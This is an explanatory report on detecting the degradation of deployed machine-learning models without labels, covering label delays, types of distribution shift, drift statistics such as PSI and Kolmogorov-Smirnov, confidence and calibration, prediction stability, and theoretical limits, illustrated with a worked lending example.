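# Detecting model degradation without labels from output distributions and prediction stability

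## The problem of missing labels and the signals used in their place

A deployed machine-learning model predicts outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as whether a loan applicant will default, whether a card transaction is fraudulent, or whether a patient will need intensive care. The true outcome of a case is its label, and a model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the labels. Before deployment, developers measure accuracy on reference data, which are labelled cases from a period when the model worked. After deployment, they often have to wait months to measure it again, and sometimes they never can.

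Label-free monitoring means trying to detect a loss of accuracy during that gap. Much of it relies on the model's own outputs. One signal is the output distribution, which is how often the model gives each prediction or score over a batch of cases. Another is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own prediction. A third is prediction stability, which is high when predictions barely change after someone retrains the model, alters the input slightly or samples the answer again. Engineers can compute all of these on the day the model runs. The main difficulty is that how closely they track accuracy depends on what has changed in the world.

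### Why labels come late or never

In card fraud, the delay depends on which event counts as the label. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was out of use. On the system they studied, investigators had blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Most of these frauds had raised an alert. Frauds that raise no alert go unlabelled until the cardholder complains, and *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual gap between a payment and a chargeback request at nearly a month. The survey adds that some cardholders never notice a fraud, and that some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free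 Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, counts the delay until disputes and investigations close, and gives a range of 30 to 180 days.

These figures do not conflict, because they measure the time to different events. The longest delay matters most for monitoring, because a payment that nobody has disputed is only assumed to be genuine. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

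In credit, the delay in getting labels is part of the definition of default. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) follows European Banking Authority guidelines, under which a borrower defaults when they fall more than 90 days behind on a material obligation (bankruptcy and several other events also count). Lenders then need a window in which to look for such events. *LendNova* (2026), a credit-scoring system built on language models, uses 18 months and counts a card customer as a bad risk if, within that time, the lender writes the account off or the customer falls 90 days behind. Solozobov gives 12 to 36 months for consumer credit generally. Applicants whom the lender turns down never receive a label, since they have no loan to repay.

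Using only the labels that have arrived so far also introduces error. In a lender's records, a loan that has not defaulted yet looks the same as one that never will. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, trained default classifiers on a snapshot from a data set of 4.2 million mortgages and treated the unfinished labels as final. For the six youngest origination years, the predicted default rates were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. The size of the error depends on what they call maturity, the share of a cohort's eventual defaults that have already happened. If 8% of a year's loans will default within seven years and 40% of those defaults have occurred, the records show a default rate of 3.2%, which an analyst who treats it as final would mistake for a sign that lending has become safer.

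Dividing by the expected maturity removes much of this error. On mortgages, it cut the error of the classifiers' predicted rates by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% in the crisis years 2006–2012. In a replication on small-business loans and federal civil cases, it cut the error by 73% and 91%, respectively. But using early labels this way requires a model of how quickly outcomes arrive, and the correction estimates that timing from older cohorts. In a worked example from Yin and colleagues, a cohort defaults 30% faster than its predecessors, and a standard correction applied after two years overstates its seven-year default rate by 19%.

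Label delays vary widely within hospitals. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed models in a single large healthcare organisation. Labels for a model predicting transfer to intensive care typically arrived in 24 to 72 hours. Sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days, 30-day outcomes after a scan took 7 to 30 days, and confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. Kopanitsa also points out that a warning may prompt earlier treatment, which may prevent the outcome that would have proved the warning right. Waiting longer for labels does not solve this problem.

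Deployment can also stop the supply of labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* observes that if software alone reports normal chest X-rays, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with its report, so the usual discrepancy audits lapse. The paper suggests sending a random selection of the "normal" images to radiologists anyway. Buying labels for a small random sample is possible in many settings and is the obvious alternative to any label-free signal.

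### How an unchanged model loses accuracy

Most deployed models stay fixed after training: the same input gives the same output next year. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, draw the consequence that a lasting change in such a model's performance can only come from a change in the data, provided the surrounding software works. A brief dip may be luck. Kopanitsa's hospital models had no change to their parameters, thresholds or intended use during the study, and one of them, which warned of deterioration in ward patients, still went from an AUROC of 0.82 at validation to 0.78 after its first six months in service. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not.)

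Statisticians classify shifts in data by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. Suppose a lender has two kinds of applicant. In the reference period, 80% of applicants are salaried, and 5% of those default; the other 20% are self-employed, and 20% of those default. The lender's model has learned both rates exactly. Because both are below one half, it predicts "will repay" for everyone, with 95% confidence for salaried applicants and 80% for self-employed applicants. Overall, 8% of applicants default, so the model is right 92% of the time.

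Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. This would happen if the lender started advertising to tradespeople and half of all applicants were now self-employed, with the default rate in each group unchanged. Label shift means that the frequency of the labels changes while the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. This would happen if defaults doubled to 16% of loans, but half of defaulters and about 17% of repayers were still self-employed. Concept shift means that the relation between input and label changes. This would happen if layoffs tripled the default rate among the salaried to 15% while the mix of applicants stayed the same.

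| Situation | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | True accuracy | Model's mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference period | 20% | 5% | 20% | 92% | 92% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 20% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Label shift | 22.6% | 10.3% | 35.4% | 84% | 91.6% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 15% | 20% | 84% | 92% |

Under covariate shift, the model loses 4.5 points of accuracy because the new applicants are harder to predict, although every probability it gives is still correct. Its mean confidence falls by the same amount. Under concept shift, the accuracy loss is nearly twice as large but the model's output does not change, which illustrates a general limit on what unlabelled data can reveal. Label shift lies in between. If defaults double while the make-up of defaulters and of repayers stays constant, the default rate must rise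 within both groups of applicants, so label shift also changes the relation between input and label. The categories overlap because label shift comes from a different way of dividing the same joint distribution, by label first and then input.

The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions, which this report calls a change in the output distribution. Distinguishing this from a shift in the true labels matters because, in the table, the mix of predictions hardly moved when the frequency of true defaults doubled. According to the review, teams commonly track drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for performance because they lack labels.

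### Detecting change, detecting harm and estimating performance

A test for change compares the current batch with the reference data to check whether both plausibly come from the same distribution. A test for harmful change is narrower and checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance, such as three percentage points. Performance estimation is more ambitious than either test because it produces a figure, such as "accuracy is now 87%", without labels from the new period.

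If the self-employed fall from 20% to 5% of the invented lender's applicants, the scores change a great deal, but accuracy rises from 92% to about 94%. A test for change should raise an alarm here, and a test for harm should not. In the concept-shift case, only the test for harm should raise one. An alarm does not provide a performance figure. A performance estimate does, and it can serve as a harm test if someone compares it with the tolerance, but an estimator that is typically off by four points is no use for checking a tolerance of three.

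According to Kivimäki and colleagues, teams without labels historically monitored only shifts in the data, hoping these would indicate shifts in performance, and retrained models needlessly as a result. Solozobov reports that Eck and colleagues (2022) ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, a standard check for changed distributions, on deployed supply-chain models. Every result was highly significant, but none was operationally meaningful. Batch size alone can produce this result, because with enough cases even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

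One response is to decide in advance how much change is tolerable. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) propose that a bank portfolio's population still "resembles" the old one if no risk category's share has moved by more than a chosen amount δ. They show that the portfolio's average default probability can then move by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default probabilities. With δ at 5 points and four categories whose default probabilities are 1%, 3%, 8% and 20%, the bound is 1.6 points. The largest possible movement is 1.2 points, because the shares add up to 100% and a gain in one category means a loss in another. The bound assumes that the default probability within each category stays fixed, so it would not reflect any rise in those probabilities caused by the layoffs in the example.

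The Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, makes a related distinction. It separates "outcomes analysis", which compares model outputs with real outcomes, from "ongoing monitoring", which checks whether a model performs as expected while products, clients and markets change. It lets banks choose their monitoring methods.

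### Signals from the distribution of scores

All the signals below are available as soon as the model scores a batch, so a team can check them before anyone acts on the predictions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, places label-free monitoring at that point and label-based monitoring after it.

The most common signal in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides the range of scores into bins, counts the share of cases in each bin in the reference period (r) and in the current period (c), and adds up over the bins:

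PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive otherwise, because c − r and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four bins by predicted risk.

| Bin | Reference share r | Current share c | c − r | ln(c / r) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.0288 |
| Lower middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
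| Upper middle | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| Highest risk | 10% | 18% | 0.08 | 0.588 | 0.0470 |

The PSI is the sum of the last column, about 0.078. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a value above 0.25 may warrant a new model. Potgieter and colleagues trace the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who offered the thresholds without reference to sample size or any defined amount of harm. The example therefore counts as little change, even though the share of applicants in the riskiest bin has nearly doubled.

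Whether chance could produce 0.078 is a matter of arithmetic. Two samples from an unchanged population never match exactly, so the PSI is always somewhat above zero. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out its sampling distribution, which Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, restates and extends. With n reference cases, m current cases and no real change, the quantity

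PSI × nm / (n + m)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus one. With 1,000 cases in each period the multiplier is 500. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time, so chance alone pushes the PSI above 7.81 / 500, or about 0.016, only 5% of the time. The observed value is five times that, and the probability of getting it from an unchanged population is below one in a million.

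The same 0.078 is much weaker evidence of change in smaller batches. At 200 cases per period, it is just under the 5% cut-off. At 100 cases per period, the cut-off is 0.156, and an unchanged population would cross the customary 0.10 line about one time in six. Potgieter and colleagues simulated the 0.25 line for a fixed reference population. With 50 borrowers in ten categories and no shift, the rule required a new model in 24% of runs. With 500 borrowers and a real shift of size 0.1 on the same scale, it did so in 0.03% of runs. They present the second result as a failure to detect the shift, but the rule arguably worked as it should, since 0.1 is well below 0.25. However, nobody has shown that 0.25 is the size at which a shift does damage. The chi-square cut-off does not show this either, because it only tests whether the scores have changed, which is the first and easiest of the three tasks.

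An empty bin makes the logarithm in the PSI undefined, and a common fix is to set a minimum share for every bin. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system that detects anomalies in ship movements, uses a minimum of one in a million. With that minimum, a bin that held 1% of the reference cases and holds none today adds 0.092 to the PSI, nearly all of the customary allowance. Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays defined when a bin is empty, wherever small categories occur. The PSI also depends on the bin boundaries, and with only one bin it is always zero.

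The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance avoids bins altogether. For every possible score s, the analyst computes the share of reference cases scoring at or below s and the share of current cases doing so, and takes the largest gap between the two:

D = max |R(s) − C(s)|

In the four-bin example, the cumulative shares at the bin edges are 40, 70 and 90% for the reference period and 30, 60 and 82% for the current one. The largest gap is 0.10, so the distance on the unbinned scores must be at least 0.10. By the standard approximation that *Harbormaster* uses, a distance that large with 1,000 cases in each period has a probability of about 0.0001 if nothing has changed. The approximation assumes continuous scores; Potgieter and colleagues warn that with a handful of discrete categories the critical values depend on the reference distribution. *Harbormaster* applies both measures to its input features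 and flags a feature if its PSI reaches 0.25, or if its PSI reaches 0.10 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov probability is below 0.05. This combined rule would not flag the example either, because its PSI is below 0.10, even though its Kolmogorov-Smirnov probability is well below 0.05.

### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Mean confidence is the average, over a batch, of the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Unlike the PSI, it estimates accuracy when the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are right. The average chance of being right then equals the average confidence, whatever the mix of cases. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that under this assumption mean confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy, meaning that it has no systematic error and approaches the true value as the batch grows.

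They also derive a margin of error. If the predictions are independent, the number of correct ones is like the number of heads from tossing coins with different biases. The variance of the batch accuracy is then the sum of c(1 − c) over all cases divided by n², where c is now a case's confidence. For 1,000 loans in the lender's reference period, this gives 92% plus or minus 1.6 points. For 100 loans, the margin is plus or minus 5 points, which would hide the whole drop in accuracy in the covariate-shift example. Kivimäki and colleagues note that most monitoring needs estimates from hundreds of cases, while published tests of such estimators have used thousands or tens of thousands.

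The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a model is from calibration. The analyst groups predictions by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For the lender, the error is zero both in the reference period and after the covariate shift. After the concept shift, the model has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85% on salaried applicants, who are 80% of the total. The error is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points, which equals the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy across all applicants.

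Measuring calibration requires labels, so a monitor can establish it on reference data but must assume that it holds in the new period. The assumption holds in the covariate-shift row of the table because the model had learned both groups' default rates perfectly. Real models learn little about some regions of the input space, and a shift into one of those regions can break calibration even if the relation between input and label stays the same. Solozobov lists overconfident wrong predictions as a blind spot of this signal.

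Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over all the possible answers:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is 0.20 for the lender's salaried applicants (95% and 5%) and 0.50 for the self-employed (80% and 20%). With only two possible answers, entropy adds no information about a single case beyond its confidence, because entropy falls steadily as confidence rises. With three or more answers, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. Probabilities of 60, 40 and 0% have an entropy of 0.67, while 60, 20 and 20% have an entropy of 0.95, because the first set gives one answer no probability. Monitors compare a batch's mean entropy with its reference value. Unlike mean confidence, mean entropy does not translate directly into an accuracy, and converting it requires a further step fitted on labelled data.

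### Signals from prediction stability

Stability signals require extra runs or extra models, whereas the signals described so far require one run of one model. The extra outputs can show that a prediction is fragile even when a single run gives it a high confidence score.

The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when the input changes slightly. To measure it, the monitor makes several altered copies of each case, runs the model on each copy, and averages how often the answer differs from the original across copies and cases. The alteration might be a 1% change in stated income for a loan, a little noise for an image, or a rewording for a question to a language model. It must be small enough that the correct answer stays the same, because otherwise a flip would not indicate a problem. A rising flip rate means that more cases lie close to a boundary between two answers. A similar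 signal for language models is the share of answers that differ from the most common one when the model is sampled several times on the same input.

Disagreement between retrained models works on the training side. A team trains two or more models by the same recipe, varying only the random starting point, the order of the data or the sample drawn from it. On a batch of n current cases,

disagreement rate = (number of cases where the two predictions differ) / n

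The formula uses no labels. When two models give different answers to a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, so Solozobov lists "all models degrade identically" as the blind spot of this signal. For example, models trained on the same outdated loans will agree that salaried applicants are safe, even if that is no longer true.

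Prediction churn has the same formula, but it compares successive versions of a deployed system, which usually differ in data or design, so it is harder to interpret. If the old version is right on 90% of cases and the new one on 92%, churn could be as low as 2%, if the new version fixes some old mistakes and makes no new ones, or as high as 18%, if the two versions never err on the same case. Accuracy rises by two points either way. Churn combines improvement with random variation from retraining, and the disagreement rate between two models of the same version shows how much of it is random.

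For all of these quantities, the warning sign is a change from the reference value. A flip rate of 6% may be normal for a difficult task, but a rise from 6% on reference data to, say, 11% in the current batch needs attention.

### Alarms, and two meanings of "early"

A signal becomes an alarm when someone sets a threshold. Judging the alarm requires both its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless periods in which the monitor raises an alarm, and its detection rate, which is the share of harmful shifts that it flags.

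A test at eBay illustrates the trade-off between detection and false alarms, though it monitored the random assignment of web traffic to 100 buckets rather than a predictive model. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 291 sound experiments and 33 in which they had planted a slight imbalance. Pearson's chi-square test flagged all 33 planted faults but also 30 of the sound experiments, a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 10%. A test on the PSI flagged 32 faults and no sound experiments. Lowering its cut-off by a quarter caught the last fault without any false alarms, but lowering it by 43% produced three. These detection rates apply to faults of the size that Nie and colleagues chose to plant, and the same caution applies to every detection rate from an experiment with artificial shifts.

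Monitoring more signals also raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that watches 20 independent signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will see at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless periods. Ba proposes using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised.

A label-free alarm is worth having only for its lead time, the interval between the alarm and the date on which labels would have revealed the degradation. Suppose a lender uses an 18-month label window, and its model degrades on loans granted in January. An alarm that March, two months after the degradation began, has a lead time of 16 months, because the labels are not complete until July of the following year.

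An alarm can be "early" because it comes before the labels arrive or because it comes before accuracy falls. Lead time measures only the first. This standard is easy to meet when labels take 18 months, since a monitor can detect a loss that is already a year old and still count as early. Predicting a loss before it happens requires a signal that changes before accuracy does. A gradual shift may provide one if a few unfamiliar cases appear before there are enough of them to lower accuracy noticeably. A sudden shift gives no such warning because it changes the outputs, if at all, on the same day as accuracy.

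Published findings do not always distinguish between signals that appear before labels arrive and signals that appear before performance declines. In Kopanitsa's hospital study, missing input fields and delays in the data feed were visible "before or alongside" the decline in performance, and well before the labels for the slower tasks. This is stronger evidence that the signals precede the labels than that they precede the decline. The study also found that calibration deteriorated before AUROC did, but both take labels to measure, so this is no evidence that a hospital could have known sooner without them.

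## What theory says about inferring accuracy from a model's own outputs

In the lender's concept-shift example, accuracy fell by eight points while the model's outputs stayed the same. This can happen to any fixed model, and no statistic computed from the outputs alone could detect it. Some theoretical results do allow accuracy to be inferred from outputs, but each requires an assumption about what has changed in the world.

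### Two worlds with the same outputs

Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.85, and 200 of them have a confidence of 0.90. In world A, nothing has changed since the reference period. The model gets 180 of those 200 right and 670 of the other 800, so its accuracy is 85%. World B has the same 1,000 inputs, but the relation between input and label has changed for those 200. The model now gets only 110 of them (55%) right and still gets 670 of the other 800, so its accuracy is 78%.

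A monitor without labels cannot tell which world it is in:

1. The model is fixed, so the same inputs produce the same outputs in both worlds.
2. Mean confidence, entropy, the PSI and every other signal computed from the outputs therefore have the same values in both.
3. Stability signals do not help. Slightly altered copies of the inputs are the same in both worlds, and so are any models that the team retrains on the reference data. The raw inputs add nothing either.
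4. Any rule that turns this information into an estimate or an alarm must therefore give the same result in both worlds.

An estimate of 85% is exact in world A and seven points too high in world B. An estimate of 81.5% is 3.5 points off in both, which is the smallest worst-case error any single estimate can have. An alarm goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate for this shift equals its false alarm rate, and a more sensitive threshold raises both. Larger batches do not change this, because the argument holds for any number of cases.

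*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Even if someone monitoring a model knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference period and the exact distribution of inputs in the new period, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new period is identifiable (the available information allows only one value for it) if and only if that information also allows only one relation between input and label in the new period.

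One half of the proof is that if only one relation is possible, it determines the accuracy. For the other half, Garg and colleagues take two relations that both fit the information but differ for some inputs. They construct a classifier that predicts "no" wherever "yes" is more probable under relation 1 than under relation 2, and "yes" wherever it is less probable. This classifier makes more errors under relation 1, so the same information is compatible with two accuracies. They chose this classifier to make the accuracies differ. A particular model might have the same accuracy under both relations because its gains and losses cancel, but nobody could know this without labels.

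Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In the label-shift example, the lender could see only that the self-employed share of applicants had risen from 20% to 22.6%. If only the mix of applicants has changed, accuracy is 91.6%, but if defaults have doubled while the make-up of defaulters and of repayers has stayed the same, it is 84%. A method that gives the right answer under one assumption gives the wrong answer under the other.

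Garg and colleagues make the same point with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each label. The covariate-shift and label-shift errors generally differ, which is enough to support their conclusion. They state that the errors differ for every classifier, but they missed an exception because of a sign error in their proof. The two errors are equal if the labels are equally common in the reference period and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves.

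### When mean confidence equals accuracy

Kivimäki and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the model is calibrated in the new period, which excludes world B. Let S be the confidence of a random new prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every s. Averaging over all values of S gives

accuracy = E[C] = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = E[S]

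The mean confidence of a batch has the same expected value as the confidence of a single case, so it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. It is also consistent, because its variance shrinks to zero as the batch grows. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the mean of n independent confidences has a variance of at most 1/(4n). For 500 cases, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

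The same proof works separately for each predicted class, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses it to estimate how often each verdict of a safety classifier is right. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025), a follow-up by Kivimäki and others, treats the numbers of true and false positives and negatives as random variables. This extends the approach to precision (the share of positive predictions that are right), recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds) and F1, which combines the two.

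Kivimäki and colleagues take their confidence interval from the central 95% of the distribution of the number of correct predictions, a Poisson binomial distribution. A batch of 500 has too many combinations of right and wrong answers to add up, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the exact probabilities almost instantly. When the scores were calibrated, these intervals contained the true batch accuracy in roughly 95% of 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500. The fixed-width bands in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library from a company that employs two of the four authors, were much too wide.

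Such an interval accounts for chance variation but not for miscalibration. In the two-world example, the interval is about 83% to 87% in both worlds, even though accuracy in World B is 78%.

### What the synthetic experiments found

In their first experiment, Kivimäki and colleagues drew confidence scores at random and then drew each label with the probability its score implied, which made the scores calibrated by construction. They shifted the mix of scores in small steps so that accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. Mean confidence matched accuracy on average at every step.

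They compared mean confidence with average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues. It finds the confidence cut-off below which the share of reference cases equals the model's error rate on those cases, then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases below that cut-off. This method underestimated accuracy more as the shift grew. The comparison favours mean confidence, because the data satisfy its assumption exactly.

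The second experiment is more informative because the models had to learn from data. Each case had two features and a yes-or-no label, and 20% of the training cases were hard to predict. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven types of model on 100,000 cases and adjusted the models' confidence scores on another 25,000. They then raised the share of hard cases in stages to as much as 60%, keeping the relation between input and label fixed. At each stage, they estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 cases.

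In one scenario, the best boundary between the labels was a straight line, and every model came close to the best possible accuracy. Mean confidence was off by 1.3 points on average with adjusted scores and by 2.4 points with raw ones. Chance alone would produce an error of about one point in batches of this size. Average thresholded confidence was off by 4.9 points with adjusted scores, but it did better than mean confidence for random forests at the largest shift.

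The other scenario had circular boundaries. The table gives results with adjusted scores for four of the models, before the shift and when the shift was largest.

| Model | True accuracy | Calibration error | Average error of mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 92.0% → 87.0% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 0.9 → 1.0 points |
| Random forest | 90.6% → 84.4% | 1.1% → 4.1% | 0.9 → 1.5 points |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.4% → 16.2% | 1.2 → 15.4 points |
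| Logistic regression | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.1% → 27.2% | 1.4 → 26.8 points |

The estimate closely tracked a five-point loss of accuracy for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression lost 28 points, and the estimate reflected almost none of that loss. Logistic regression and naive Bayes were too simple to represent a circle. Their accuracy equaled the share of negative labels at every stage, so they were evidently predicting "negative" for nearly every case while the share of positives rose from 20% to 48%.

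Calibration failed for these two models even though this was a pure covariate shift. Before the shift, the adjusted scores of logistic regression had the lowest calibration error in the table, so a good result on reference data did not predict the failure.

Across all models and degrees of shift, the error of the estimate correlated closely with the calibration error. With adjusted scores, the correlation was 0.980 in the straight-line scenario and 0.991 in the circular one. The two failing models probably account for much of the higher correlation, but no model failed this way in the straight-line scenario. All these results come from simulated data with two features. Kivimäki and colleagues knew of no real tabular data set with a pure covariate shift. They could not use a recent benchmark of shifts in tabular data because every data set in it showed concept shift, which is some evidence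 that the assumption of pure covariate shift often fails in practice.

### Calibration error limits the error of the estimate

The link between calibration error and estimation error also has a proof. Let p(s) be the share of new cases with confidence s, and let a(s) be the share of those predictions that are right. Accuracy is the sum of p(s) × a(s) over all confidence levels, and mean confidence is the sum of p(s) × s. Subtracting one from the other gives

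accuracy − mean confidence = Σ p(s) × (a(s) − s)

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|accuracy − mean confidence| ≤ Σ p(s) × |a(s) − s|

The right-hand side is the expected calibration error, with a separate group for each confidence level. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues derive this bound in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024), as part of a more general result for metrics that average a score over cases.

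In world B, 20% of the predictions are 35 points overconfident, so the calibration error is 7 points. The estimate is also off by 7 points, because no underconfidence offsets the overconfidence. When a model is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others, the errors can cancel in the estimate. In the circular scenario, naive Bayes's raw scores had a calibration error of 21.4% before any shift, but their mean was 2.1 points from the true accuracy. A small calibration error therefore guarantees a good estimate, but an estimate can also be good when the calibration error is large. The bound applies to long-run accuracy, and in a finite batch, chance adds to the error.

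### Checking calibration takes labels

To use the bound, a team would have to know the calibration error in the new period, which it can't measure from unlabeled data. If it had labels, it could measure accuracy directly. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) makes the same objection to a related method, which estimates error from the disagreement between models.

The *Note* tested image classifiers on pictures from a different source than their training data and found markedly worse calibration. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows that adjusting confidence scores on reference data can leave a model worse calibrated on shifted data than making no adjustment. Kivimäki and colleagues reply that the common pessimism rests largely on results from image classifiers and from one adjustment method, temperature scaling, which divides all of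 a model's raw scores by a single constant. In their own experiments, calibration usually worsened only slightly as the shift grew. But logistic regression and naive Bayes were exceptions, and a team without labels would not know whether its own model was also an exception.

In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) estimate calibration error under label shift without new labels. They first estimate how much more or less common each label has become, then reweight the reference cases accordingly. They report reliable estimates on image data with artificial label shifts, and better ones when they supplied the true label frequencies. The method assumes that the shift is a label shift, which is equally hard to check without labels.

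Another response is to estimate an upper bound on the error instead of its exact size. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) found that error predictions from three earlier methods were further off as the true error increased. The paper proposes an upper bound that held in effectively all of its tests.

### Four combinations of outputs and accuracy

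A model's outputs may change or stay the same, and its accuracy may fall or not. All four combinations are possible for the lender's model. In the reference period, the model's accuracy and mean confidence are both 92%.

| Outputs | Accuracy | What happens | True accuracy | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change | Falls | The self-employed share rises from 20% to 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
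| Change | Does not fall | The self-employed share drops to 5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Stay the same | Falls | The default rate of salaried applicants triples to 15% | 84% | 92% |
| Stay the same | Does not fall | Default rates move to 6% for the salaried and 16% for the self-employed | 92% | 92% |

A calibrated model's mean confidence moves in the same direction as its accuracy, so it can be used to distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one when the outputs change. No label-free method can make this distinction if the outputs stay the same. In the last row, the model's probabilities are wrong for both groups of applicants, but the errors cancel.

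In one astronomy study, model outputs changed as performance fell. Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, trained three models to identify quasars, using objects from one part of the sky. Where the Milky Way adds many more stars, the models' F1 score fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2. Estimates from calibrated confidence tracked this drop, with an average error over the whole survey of 11–12% of the true score. Humphrey and colleagues warn that the method may miss losses caused by concept shift, and report that it was less accurate in preliminary tests on other data with concept shift.

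In the supply-chain models of Eck and colleagues, every test for change was significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms when a change does no harm.

Solozobov changed the relation between input and label in a set of Lending Club loans while leaving the applicants' features alone. All four monitors, which tracked scores, features, entropy and confidence, showed exactly zero change in every period. The unchanged features guaranteed this result, so the test confirms that the software works as intended but adds no evidence for the theory. It also cannot show how often real changes in lending leave the features untouched.

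### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on estimating performance without labels still relies mainly on strong assumptions about where the change originates. The most common assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays fixed. The labelled reference cases then remain valid evidence, and the analyst only has to reweight them to match the new mix. Each case's weight is the frequency of its input in the new period divided by the frequency of that input in the reference period.

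When the self-employed share of the lender's applicants rises from 20% to 50%, a self-employed reference case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and a salaried one gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The estimated error rate is

0.2 × 2.5 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% = 12.5%

which gives the correct accuracy of 87.5%. Unlike mean confidence, this calculation does not need a calibrated model, because it uses the errors that the model made on reference data. Białek and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the weights to recalibrate the model for the new mix of inputs.

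Reweighting requires overlap, which means every kind of input in the new period must also occur in the reference data. If the lender starts accepting students and the reference data contain none, there are no student cases to reweight. With only three students in the reference data, the estimate would depend heavily on whether those three happened to repay. Mean confidence is also unreliable for such unfamiliar inputs, so Kivimäki and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs as well. Monitoring inputs doesn't require labels, but checking that the relation between input and label has stayed fixed does.

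Under label shift, the analyst reweights by label instead and must infer the new label frequencies from the inputs or outputs. In the lender's reference data, 50% of defaulters and 17.4% of repayers are self-employed. If a share d of the new applicants will default, the self-employed share must be 0.5 × d + 0.174 × (1 − d). Setting this equal to the observed 22.6% gives d = 16%. The model predicts that everyone will repay, so its estimated accuracy is 84%, which matches its true accuracy. With two labels, this method requires only that their input distributions differ. With more than two, it requires that no label's input distribution be a weighted combination of the others.

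The estimate can still be very imprecise. With 1,000 new applicants, the self-employed share has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which becomes about 8 points for the default rate. The data would fit any default rate from 8% to 24%, so the lender could hardly distinguish a doubling of defaults from no change.

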